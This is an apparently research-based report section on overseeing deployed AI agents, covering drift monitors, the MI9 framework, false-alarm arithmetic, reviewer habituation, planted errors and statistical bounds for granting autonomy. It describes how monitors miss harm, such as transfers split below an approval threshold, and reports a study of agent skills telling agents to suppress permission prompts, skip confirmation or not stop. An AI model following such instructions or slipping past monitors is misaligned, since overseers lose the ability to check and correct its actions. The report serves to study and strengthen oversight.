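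### Statistical tests for drift

Drift tests compare an agent's recent behaviour with a baseline. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe a monitor called RiskGate that applies one such test to the last 200 tool calls. It measures the difference between the recent mix of calls, *p*, and the normal mix, *q*:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* log<sub>2</sub>(*p<sub>k</sub>* / *q<sub>k</sub>*)

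where *k* runs over the types of call. Suppose a bank's agent normally makes 70% balance checks, 20% transfers and 10% account changes. If transfers rise to 40% and balance checks fall to 50%, *D* is about 0.16 bits. In the paper's example, the alarm threshold is 0.085 bits, so this would trigger an alarm. RiskGate sets the threshold by simulating 5,000 samples of normal behaviour and choosing a value that very few of them exceed.

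The test detects changes in the mix but cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Transfers might rise because an attacker has taken control or because it is payday. The test also misses harm that barely changes the mix. In another of the paper's examples, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to one destination to stay below the $5,000 threshold for a second approval, which moves *D* by only about 0.002 bits. A sequence rule easily catches this by flagging three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the threshold but together reach it. The test would also miss a mistake that an agent has been making since its first day, because the mistake is part of the baseline.

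### MI9, a combined framework

Wang, Singhal and colleagues, in *MI9*, propose a framework that combines rules and drift tests with controls on an agent's permissions. Most of the authors work in model risk management at Barclays. The framework has six components:

| Component | Function |
|---|---|
| Agency-Risk Index | Scores the agent on twelve criteria for autonomy, adaptability and memory, then assigns one of four risk tiers |
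| Telemetry schema | Records tool calls, messages between agents, and internal events such as a change of goal |
| Continuous authorization | Reconsiders permissions when the agent's goal or behaviour changes |
| Conformance engine | Checks the order and timing of events |
| Drift detection | Compares behaviour with a separate baseline for each goal |
| Graduated containment | Adds monitoring, blocks new plans, removes tools, or moves the agent into a simulated environment |

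Separate baselines make sense because an agent that switches from research to trading should behave differently. The timing rules need more care. In one example, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the agent's request. This rule protects the money only if the harness holds the transfer during that time. Otherwise, the monitor detects the missing approval a minute after the money has gone.

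The evidence for MI9 is weak. In the only test, versions of Google's Gemini model wrote 1,033 scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and calculated the scores. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, against 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools, but these figures largely reflect a language model's predictions of how each system would perform. Only 11 scenarios concerned healthcare. Even in this simulation, MI9 blocked 57.8% of attempted violations. Its "false positive rate" is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of harmless actions that raised an alert, so an operator cannot use it to predict how many false alarms reviewers would face.

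### Why most alerts can be false

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall detects 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless actions, it raises 999 false alarms. Reviewers then receive 1,089 alerts, of which only 8.3% are real.

The table changes only the false-alarm rate and assumes that each alert takes five minutes to review.

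| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Total alerts | Real alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 5,085 | 1.8% | 424 hours |
| 1% | 999 | 1,089 | 8.3% | 91 hours |
| 0.4% | 400 | 490 | 18% | 41 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 190 | 47% | 16 hours |

In every row of the table, ten harmful actions trigger no alert. Raising recall from 90% to 99% would reduce that number to one and barely affect the workload, because it would add only nine alerts.

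By the same arithmetic, a detector can look better in a test than in real use. Half of the flags from the detector of false successes were correct in a test where about 7% of runs were false successes. If only one run in a thousand were a false success, about 1.3% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

False alarms, like errors, accumulate over a long run. If each action has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 100 independent actions have a 63% chance of raising at least one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. Too many alerts tire reviewers, who may begin to approve actions without checking them.

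### What a monitor can do

| Response | Reversible action, such as a corrected address | Irreversible action, such as a settled payment |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Often enough if someone reviews the log soon | Useful as evidence but gives no protection |
| Warn the agent or a person | Suitable for mild doubts | Helps only if it comes before the action and someone responds |
| Pause for a decision | Usually too slow for routine work | Suitable when the case is uncertain and delay is safe |
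| Block | Suitable for clear violations | Suitable for clear violations, before the call runs |
| Roll back | Restores the earlier state | Not possible |
| Hand over to a person | Suitable when the agent is stuck or keeps failing | Suitable before the action; afterwards a person can only limit the damage |

Many actions can be reversed only for a limited time. A clinic can cancel a prescription before the patient collects it, and a bank may be able to recall a payment before it settles. Detecting the problem, deciding what to do and intervening must all happen within that time. Even a rollback may not undo everything, because someone may already have acted on the incorrect record.

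An alert that arrives after an irreversible action comes too late to undo it. The operator can still tell the customer, suspend the agent and prevent a repetition, but a hospital or bank can't replace an approval step with such an alert. For a monitor to replace that step, the harness has to wait for the monitor's verdict before it makes the call. For most payments, this delay is acceptable even if the judge takes four seconds. A drift test that needs 200 calls can't stop the first bad payment, so it is better suited to lowering an agent's authority than to stopping individual actions.

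An agent can still complete its task after a monitor blocks a call. In 400 simulated evacuation missions, Kekatos and colleagues found that their monitor reduced violations from 77% to zero, but successful deliveries of the casualty's record fell from 100% to 85%. Four in five of the missions with a blocked call still succeeded because the agent found a permitted alternative. The others failed because no permitted destination was reachable.

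Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Wang and colleagues warn that stopping a trading agent midway through its run may expose a bank to losses. Marín and Chaudhary argue that the harm from too much restriction is reversible, whereas the harm from too little can be irreversible. That is plausible when a monitor delays an invoice, but not when it blocks an insulin renewal and the patient runs out. A monitor that blocks such a renewal should immediately refer it to someone who can issue the prescription.

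### Can an operator bound the risk it cannot see?

Marín and Chaudhary also propose a general rule for deciding when an agent may act. The operator should estimate a bound on unobserved risk and allow an action *x* only if the agent's demonstrated capacity exceeds it by a safety margin ε:

*S*(*x*) ≥ *B*(*x*) + ε, where *B*(*x*) = *U*(*x*) + *SB*(*x*) + *RG*(*x*)

Here *S* is capacity, *B* is the estimated bound and *U* is the risk from drift. *SB* is the risk of treating groups of people differently, and *RG* is the risk that actions that look harmless on their own are harmful together, as with the five transfers.

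The paper calls the inequality a design principle and the completeness of its three terms a conjecture. The inequality is not a statistical bound, which would come with a stated probability of being wrong. Each term depends on a pattern that the monitor already looks for, so a harm that produces none of these patterns adds nothing to *B*. The paper suggests adding terms as new kinds of failure are found, but this means a term is added only after such a failure has happened.

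In practice, RiskGate averages the agent's margins on drift, fairness and stability into one index and checks sequences separately, rather than calculating this sum. The average can hide a serious problem. In one worked example, a lending agent gradually blocks more minority applicants. After 300 operations, the index predicts another 1,219 before trouble, but the agent breaches the fairness limit after about 181. The paper describes this forecast as conservative, but it overestimates the time left, so a warning based on it would come too late. A separate fairness check does respond in time in this example. All these numbers come from assumed inputs, and the paper reports no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

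An operator can estimate hidden harm more directly if it knows how accurate its monitor is. If *a* is the share of actions that raise an alert, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmful actions is

(*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the earlier example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to *f*. If the false-alarm rate were 0.9%, the same 1,089 alerts would imply 212 harmful actions instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues add that the correction fails when a gate raises no alerts at all, which happened with their gate in the batch with 23 defects. Recall is also hard to know, because an operator can measure it only on harms that someone has found. To find the others, people have to check a random sample of the actions that raised no alert.

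## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

A 99% approval rate is evidence that an agent is reliable only if staff checked its proposals before accepting them. Operators who want to drop an approval step often cite the approval log, but a log of clicks can't show whether staff checked the proposals.

Before making the automatic classifier the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether human reviewers would refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

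The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so they would have added very little as a second check.

Anthropic published these results to justify a product change, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People guarding a live database would probably take more care. Anthropic's engineers conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, though, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

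### Why people stop checking

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect even the first proposal a reviewer sees. Habituation develops after many correct proposals, when people begin to approve without checking. A user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Approving without checking is partly a sensible use of time, since a reviewer who has read 500 correct proposals has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

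The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to step in when it fails. Stepping in requires skill, which people keep through practice, and a grasp of the current situation, which they get from doing the work, but automation takes away both. The better the automation works, the less practice its supervisor has had when it fails. For example, a nurse who has spent two years approving an agent's renewals may no longer be quick to spot a dangerous combination of drugs, and a break, which can help a habituated reviewer, won't restore that skill.

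### Checking without finding the error

People who check an agent's work can still miss its errors. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the compulsory automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

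In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. A targeted check produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and participants failed to recognize it in five of those. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

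Reviewers' knowledge of the work seemed to matter more than their familiarity with the tool. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A clinic therefore has reason to be wary of choosing reviewers mainly for their knowledge of the software.

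*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some took the shortcut of treating passed tests as a guarantee of correct code. But developers also restricted agents before starting them and worked out plans with them, which are forms of oversight that an approval log would not record.

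### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

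| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% at around 10 sessions; about 9% for more experienced users |
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 |
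| Tool calls by other companies' agents with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks; 67% on highly complex ones |

The agent also stopped to ask questions, more often than users interrupted it and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice of approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, and in 11% it asked for approval. These questions help when the agent is uncertain, but they do not protect against mistakes it has not detected.

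Anthropic thinks users become more selective in their oversight as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Later figures offer some support for this. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of its permission requests, so they may be saving their attention for the most important decisions.

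The same data are compatible with weaker oversight. Users who get no prompts to reject can object only by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. Users also interrupted for reasons other than correcting the agent. They supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more intervention even if the users watched no more closely.

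The experienced users were also unusual. The data on experience include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have supervised differently from others even when they were new.

Either interpretation could be right, because Anthropic did not count the errors that users missed. The planted-command test is good evidence that people check poorly at individual prompts, but it did not measure how well they watch a running agent. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test, whereas checking an agent's work in medicine or finance may take much more effort. So even if the favourable interpretation is right for coders, clinicians and bank staff may not learn to supervise agents as coders do.

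### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

An approval log may also omit actions that the agent should have asked about but took without asking. One possible cause is a skill, a reusable set of written instructions that an agent loads for relevant tasks. Developers copy skills widely, so a line such as "push without confirmation" can reach many agents.

Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied 1.53 million English-language skills from public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They proceeded in three steps:

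1. They split each skill into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code, and searched these for 36 patterns of wording about oversight. This produced 1.37 million candidates.
2. They wrote rules for deciding whether a candidate loosened human control, tightened it or did neither. Context matters, because "push without confirmation" means the opposite under the heading "Never". One author labelled or reviewed 2,097 candidates, and an AI model independently labelled 1,000 of them. In the final round of 400, their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
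3. They trained a detector on the labels and applied it to all the candidates. It was right on 80% of a held-out set.

In the hand-labelled sample, weighted to represent distinct candidates, 13.3% loosened oversight and 36.4% tightened it. The detector counted at least one loosening instruction in 5.8% of all skills, or about 88,000, and at least one tightening instruction in 16.9%. Most loosening instructions (70.1%) applied unconditionally rather than only in certain situations, such as automated testing. The most common kinds told the agent to use settings that suppress permission prompts, to skip confirmation, or not to stop.

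Skills that ran system commands, installed software or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of loosening oversight, compared with other skills containing similar amounts of oversight language. They did not also tighten oversight more. The true share of skills that loosen oversight is probably above 5.8%, because the search patterns found only about a third of loosening instructions in a separate check. That one-third estimate is very uncertain.

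Many of these instructions are harmless conveniences, and Sanko and Tian measured what skills contain, not whether agents follow them. A skill can remove an approval requirement that exists only as another instruction, but it can't switch off one that the harness enforces. It can still steer the agent towards a method that the harness doesn't cover. Operators should therefore enforce important approvals in the harness and report both the approval rate and the number of actions that ran without approval.

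### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these problems reinforce one another. An agent produces more material than a person can follow, so the reviewer relies on quick impressions. The reviewer also gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes worse at judging it. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when training or evaluating the agent, they may favour confident output that is easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

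The first part of this argument draws on decades of research into automation. The feedback from tired reviewers into training is more speculative, and the paper does not measure it in a working agent. Its remedies fall into six groups:

| Remedy | Possible use in a clinic or bank |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | A clinician records a decision before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | Staff review related payments as a batch, after software has checked the routine details |
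| Behavioural monitoring | The operator tracks review times and plants known errors |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly renew prescriptions without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer has the right expertise, gains nothing from approving and has no volume target |

Each extra stop for review uses some of the attention that later cases need. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending every action to the reviewer let more danger through than sending only some. That result depends on an assumed rate of fatigue, and no people took part.

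Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, by saying that an agent asks people to authorize actions while a plan is under way rather than returning results for them to judge. The objection may still have merit. After participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study saw their results halfway through, the share of defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice may explain some of the gain, but people seem able to improve when they learn what they missed. Reviewers rarely get that feedback in ordinary approval work.

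### What an approval log can reveal

Some measures from the log are more informative than the approval rate, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | It falls while the approval rate stays the same, or does not rise for complex cases | Reviewers have learned where to look |
| Edit rate | Reviewers stop changing the agent's drafts | The drafts have improved |
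| Rejection rate | It falls as the workload grows | The agent makes fewer errors |
| Requests for evidence | Reviewers approve without opening the patient's record | The approval screen already shows what they need |

Review time is most useful at the extremes as a sign of whether someone checked the work. A reviewer who approves a long medication list in two seconds can't have read it, but one who takes two minutes may have been doing something else. Participants in the Python study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, but presumably some of the difference was the time needed to fix the code. Their heart rates and eye movements did not reliably indicate whether they had succeeded.

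Staff may also change their behaviour once they know a manager is timing them, for instance by leaving the screen open before they click. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a proposal that the operator knows is wrong and inserts among the real ones. The harness must block it even if the reviewer approves it. Operators can estimate reviewers' catch rate from the share of planted errors that reviewers reject, but not from ordinary approvals.

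Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 prescription renewals and a reviewer rejects 100, for an approval rate of 99%. As with a monitor's alerts, the number of rejections depends on how many errors the agent makes, how many of them the reviewer catches and how many correct proposals the reviewer wrongly rejects. Very different combinations can produce the same approval rate, and the log doesn't show which one occurred. The last row of the table shows what would happen, on average, if the operator added 50 planted errors.

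| | Excellent agent, careful reviewer | Weaker agent, reviewer rejecting at random | Weaker agent, reviewer catching only obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the agent | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Rejections | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rejections that were justified | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Errors approved | 0 | 495 | 400 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 50 | 0 or 1 | 10 |

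A second clinician who checked the 100 rejections would expose the random reviewer, but not the one who catches only obvious errors, because all of that reviewer's rejections were justified. Planted errors would expose both reviewers and give a rough estimate of how many errors the agent made. At a catch rate of 20%, 100 justified rejections imply about 500 errors, though with only 50 planted errors the plausible range is about 300 to 900. If the reviewer caught all 50, the catch rate would probably be at least 94%, and at most about six real errors would have got through.

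The rate at which physicians agreed with Utah's prescription agent is ambiguous in the same way. At a bank, if reviewers approve an agent's actions reflexively, that may be a reason to reclassify the agent.

These calculations assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If every planted error were a tenfold overdose, the reviewer in the last column might catch all 50 and still miss 400 real errors. In the Python study, participants resolved between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task. An operator should therefore base planted errors on past mistakes, include subtle ones, and report the catch rate for each kind of error. It should also exclude planted errors from the ordinary approval statistics and make sure that tests don't delay any patient's real renewal.

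Planting errors may make reviewers more alert. In the Python study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, a catch rate measured during regular testing would overstate how carefully people review once the testing stops.

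## How much monitoring evidence justifies more autonomy?

Once an operator knows roughly what share of errors its reviewers catch, it can begin to estimate how often the agent fails. A record with no failures makes a high failure rate unlikely, because an agent with a high rate would probably have failed by now, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Whether the record supports more autonomy depends on how low a failure rate it can demonstrate, and on whether the agent will behave the same way once its actions no longer need approval.

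### What a clean record rules out

If an agent fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

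After 250 clean cases, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250, the bound is 0.24%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 clean cases. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. This is a weaker claim than a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound, which is how people often read it. The same arithmetic applies to Utah's prescription scheme, whose stages depend on case counts.

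Whether 0.24% is low enough depends on the work. At that error rate, an agent that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year would get 240 wrong. But if staff make errors in 1% of the same cases, about 300 cases without an error are evidence that the agent does better, provided that its errors are no more serious than theirs. Checking the cases is usually harder than collecting them. An agent may process 30,000 cases in a few days, but checking whether each one was right takes 2,500 hours at five minutes per case.

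One failure raises the bound by more than half. The equation must now include the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 0.05

The shortcut becomes 4.7/*n*, and each further failure raises it again.

| Failures found | Bound after 250 cases | Bound after 1,250 cases | Cases needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.24% | 30,000 |
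| 1 | 1.9% | 0.38% | 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.50% | 63,000 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.62% | 77,500 |

After a failure, an operator may want to fix the cause and leave the failure out of the count. If so, the operator should also leave out the earlier clean cases, because they came from the agent before the fix.

The bound also assumes that reviewers recognize every failure. If they catch only one in five, the bound is five times as high. After 1,250 clean cases, the failure rate could then still be as high as 1.2%, the same bound that 250 clean cases would give with a perfect reviewer.

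### What a sample misses

In retrospective review, only the cases that someone checks count towards *n*. If one case in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer checks 100 at random, the chance of seeing any harm is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check about 3,000. Percentages can make a sample sound more thorough than it is. If ten of a clinic's 10,000 renewals are harmful and it reviews a random 10%, it has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

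Reviewing the cases that look riskiest will usually find more errors, but the error rate among those cases doesn't estimate the overall rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that finding a group of cases in which a system performs badly proves that it isn't robust, but passing hand-picked tests doesn't prove that it is. An operator needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and a targeted one to look for faults, and should report the two results separately.

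A good average can also hide a small group with a high failure rate. For example, 1,250 clean renewals might include only 40 for patients with kidney disease. The upper bound on the failure rate for those patients would be 7.2%.

### Weighting errors by severity

Treating every failure as equal would put a misspelled payment reference on a par with a payment to a thief. One alternative is to weight errors by severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether it is low, medium or high in severity. Their safety score is

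1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Suppose one agent makes low-severity errors in 4% of runs and another makes high-severity errors in 1%. Both score 0.99, although few banks would consider them equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide a rare catastrophe. Calculating a separate bound for each level of severity is clearer. An operator that found 25 minor errors and no serious ones in 1,250 cases could report a minor error rate of about 2% and a serious error rate of up to 0.24%.

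Monitoring evidence can justify more autonomy only if the log records what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. If its log records only "failure", an assessor can't tell needless interventions from missed dangers. They show mathematically that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

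### Cases that are not independent

Ten renewals for the same patient provide less evidence than one renewal each for ten patients, because the agent will tend to repeat whatever it gets right or wrong about that patient. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, measured how large this effect can be. They tested AI agents on reading the hazard statements on the official web pages for nine chemicals, with ten runs per chemical. The agent built on GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs. Treating the runs as independent, they estimated that its failure probability was between 0.05% and 3.6%, depending on the starting assumptions. When they counted each chemical only once, the range widened to between 0.4% and 33.5%.

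For cases that come in groups, statisticians often use an approximate correction:

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 1,250 renewals come from 125 patients with ten each, and ρ is 0.5, they provide as much evidence as about 227 independent cases, and the bound rises from 0.24% to about 1.3%. An operator can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures, so it should show the bound for several plausible values of ρ.

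Agents that check each other raise the same problem. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 test missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both used the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which either did. If each agent fails in 1% of cases, an operator who multiplies the two rates would expect both to fail once in 10,000 cases. With this much overlap, both would fail about 95 times. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from another vendor made no clear further difference. The 90% figure comes from one fairly small model, so operators should measure the overlap between their own agents.

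### Looking at the data repeatedly

An agent with a true failure rate of 1.2% has about a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without a failure. But if the operator restarts the count after each failure and promotes the agent after its first run of 250 clean cases, the agent is certain to pass eventually, and on average it will take only about 1,600 cases. Watching a dashboard and promoting the agent once the numbers look good creates the same problem. As Zhou and colleagues note, someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is guaranteed to get a "significant" result eventually, even if there is no real effect.

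The simplest solution is to fix the number of cases in advance and check the results once, at the end. That is hard to accept for a live agent, because nobody should ignore failures until then. A sequential test lets the operator check the results after every case. It keeps a running score that starts at 1 and rises or falls with each result.

Suppose a bank wants to show that its agent fails in less than 1% of cases, and hopes the true rate is about 0.1%. A case without a failure is slightly more likely at 0.1% than at 1%, so it multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A failure is ten times less likely at 0.1% than at 1%, so it divides the score by ten. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the score will ever reach 20 is at most 5%, however often the bank checks the score and whenever it stops monitoring.

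An agent with no failures would reach 20 after 332 cases, compared with 299 in a fixed-size test. With only 33 more cases, the bank could check the results at any time. One failure would require about 255 more clean cases, but the bank would not need to restart the count or redesign the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a version for multi-agent systems that doesn't assume the agents fail independently.

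### When the sample would have to be impossibly large

The same arithmetic applied to self-driving cars when test fleets were small. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that self-driving cars were no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

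That figure assumes a perfect record. The fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, if they were. Crashes are far more common than deaths, so about a month of driving, or 1.6 million miles, without a crash would be enough to show that the cars crashed no more often than people. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence, along with pilot studies and rules that changed as results came in.

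A bank can count wrong payments the way a car maker counts crashes. A clinic tracking the rarest and worst outcomes, such as fatal drug interactions, is more like a car maker counting deaths.

### Starting from what is already known

The RAND calculation uses only the test miles and ignores anything engineers knew beforehand, such as the results of checking a simple emergency braking system. Bayesian inference combines such prior knowledge with new data, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, and choosing the probabilities for mathematical convenience can make the result too optimistic.

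Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to self-driving cars, an assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below a demanding target ε. The method then makes the least favourable assumptions that fit this statement. If the system has met its target, it has only just done so. If it hasn't, its failure rate is just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to rule out, where a clean record is least revealing. After *n* clean cases, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

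θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

To show that the cars' fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer would need 69 million miles of driving rather than 275 million. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

The formula also applies to a payment agent. Suppose a bank wants 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases, and its target is a failure rate of one in a million. If the bank is already 95% confident that the agent meets the target, it needs no test cases. With 90% prior confidence, it needs about 7,500 cases without a failure. With 50%, it needs about 30,000, which is about the same as the ordinary calculation gives, and with 10% it needs about 52,000.

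That last result shows the method's weakness: it depends heavily on the prior confidence, which someone has to justify. Strigini (2025) uses a newly certified airliner to illustrate how much a small doubt matters. If 90% of new models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in a hundred flights, a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the 10%.

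Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. In an agent, the nearest equivalent is a limit enforced by the harness. A bank can test a cap of £50,000 per payment thoroughly enough to be confident that it works, but those tests don't show that the agent will pay the right supplier. Having 90% confidence that an agent's judgement has a one-in-a-million failure rate seems very hard to defend at present.

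The method also requires a lot of evidence after a failure. To support a claim of about four deaths per billion miles after one death, the method required 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A standard Bayesian calculation that started by treating all rates as equally likely required 1.15 billion miles.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, change the question to one that an operator can answer sooner. They ask how much longer a system can run with, say, a 95% chance of no accident. The answer depends on the clean record so far and on the prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults:

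| Prior confidence | Further operation with a 95% chance of no accident |
|---|---|
| 50% | One-fifth of the amount so far |
| 72% | Half the amount so far |
| 82% | The same amount again |
| 90% | Three times the amount so far |

An operator with 82% prior confidence and 10,000 clean cases could therefore plan for another 10,000 and then reassess. If it doubled the number of cases per day, it would have to reassess in half the time. An agent based on a language model is unlikely to be free of faults, so the table is optimistic for agents, though Bishop and colleagues explain how to extend the method to a very low failure rate. The approach suits gradual expansion because each stage depends on evidence from the last, and the operator never has to claim a failure rate that it can't demonstrate.

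### Does a record under approval predict unsupervised work?

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble past ones. But an operator who removes prior approval changes the conditions that produced the record.

The most obvious change when review ends is that nobody filters out the agent's errors. Suppose an agent gets 2% of payments wrong and a reviewer stops four out of five of these. Only 0.4% of the payments that go out are wrong, but that rate depends on both the agent and the reviewer. Without the reviewer, it would be 2%. The operator should therefore judge the agent's proposals as they were before anyone corrected or rejected them.

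Rejected proposals are hard to judge, however, because nobody sees what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with cars. If a car brakes and nothing happens, this doesn't prove that it needed to brake. An analyst can simulate the missing outcome, but the answer then depends on the simulation. In multi-step work, a rejection also changes what the agent does afterwards, so the rest of the run is no longer evidence of what it would have done alone.

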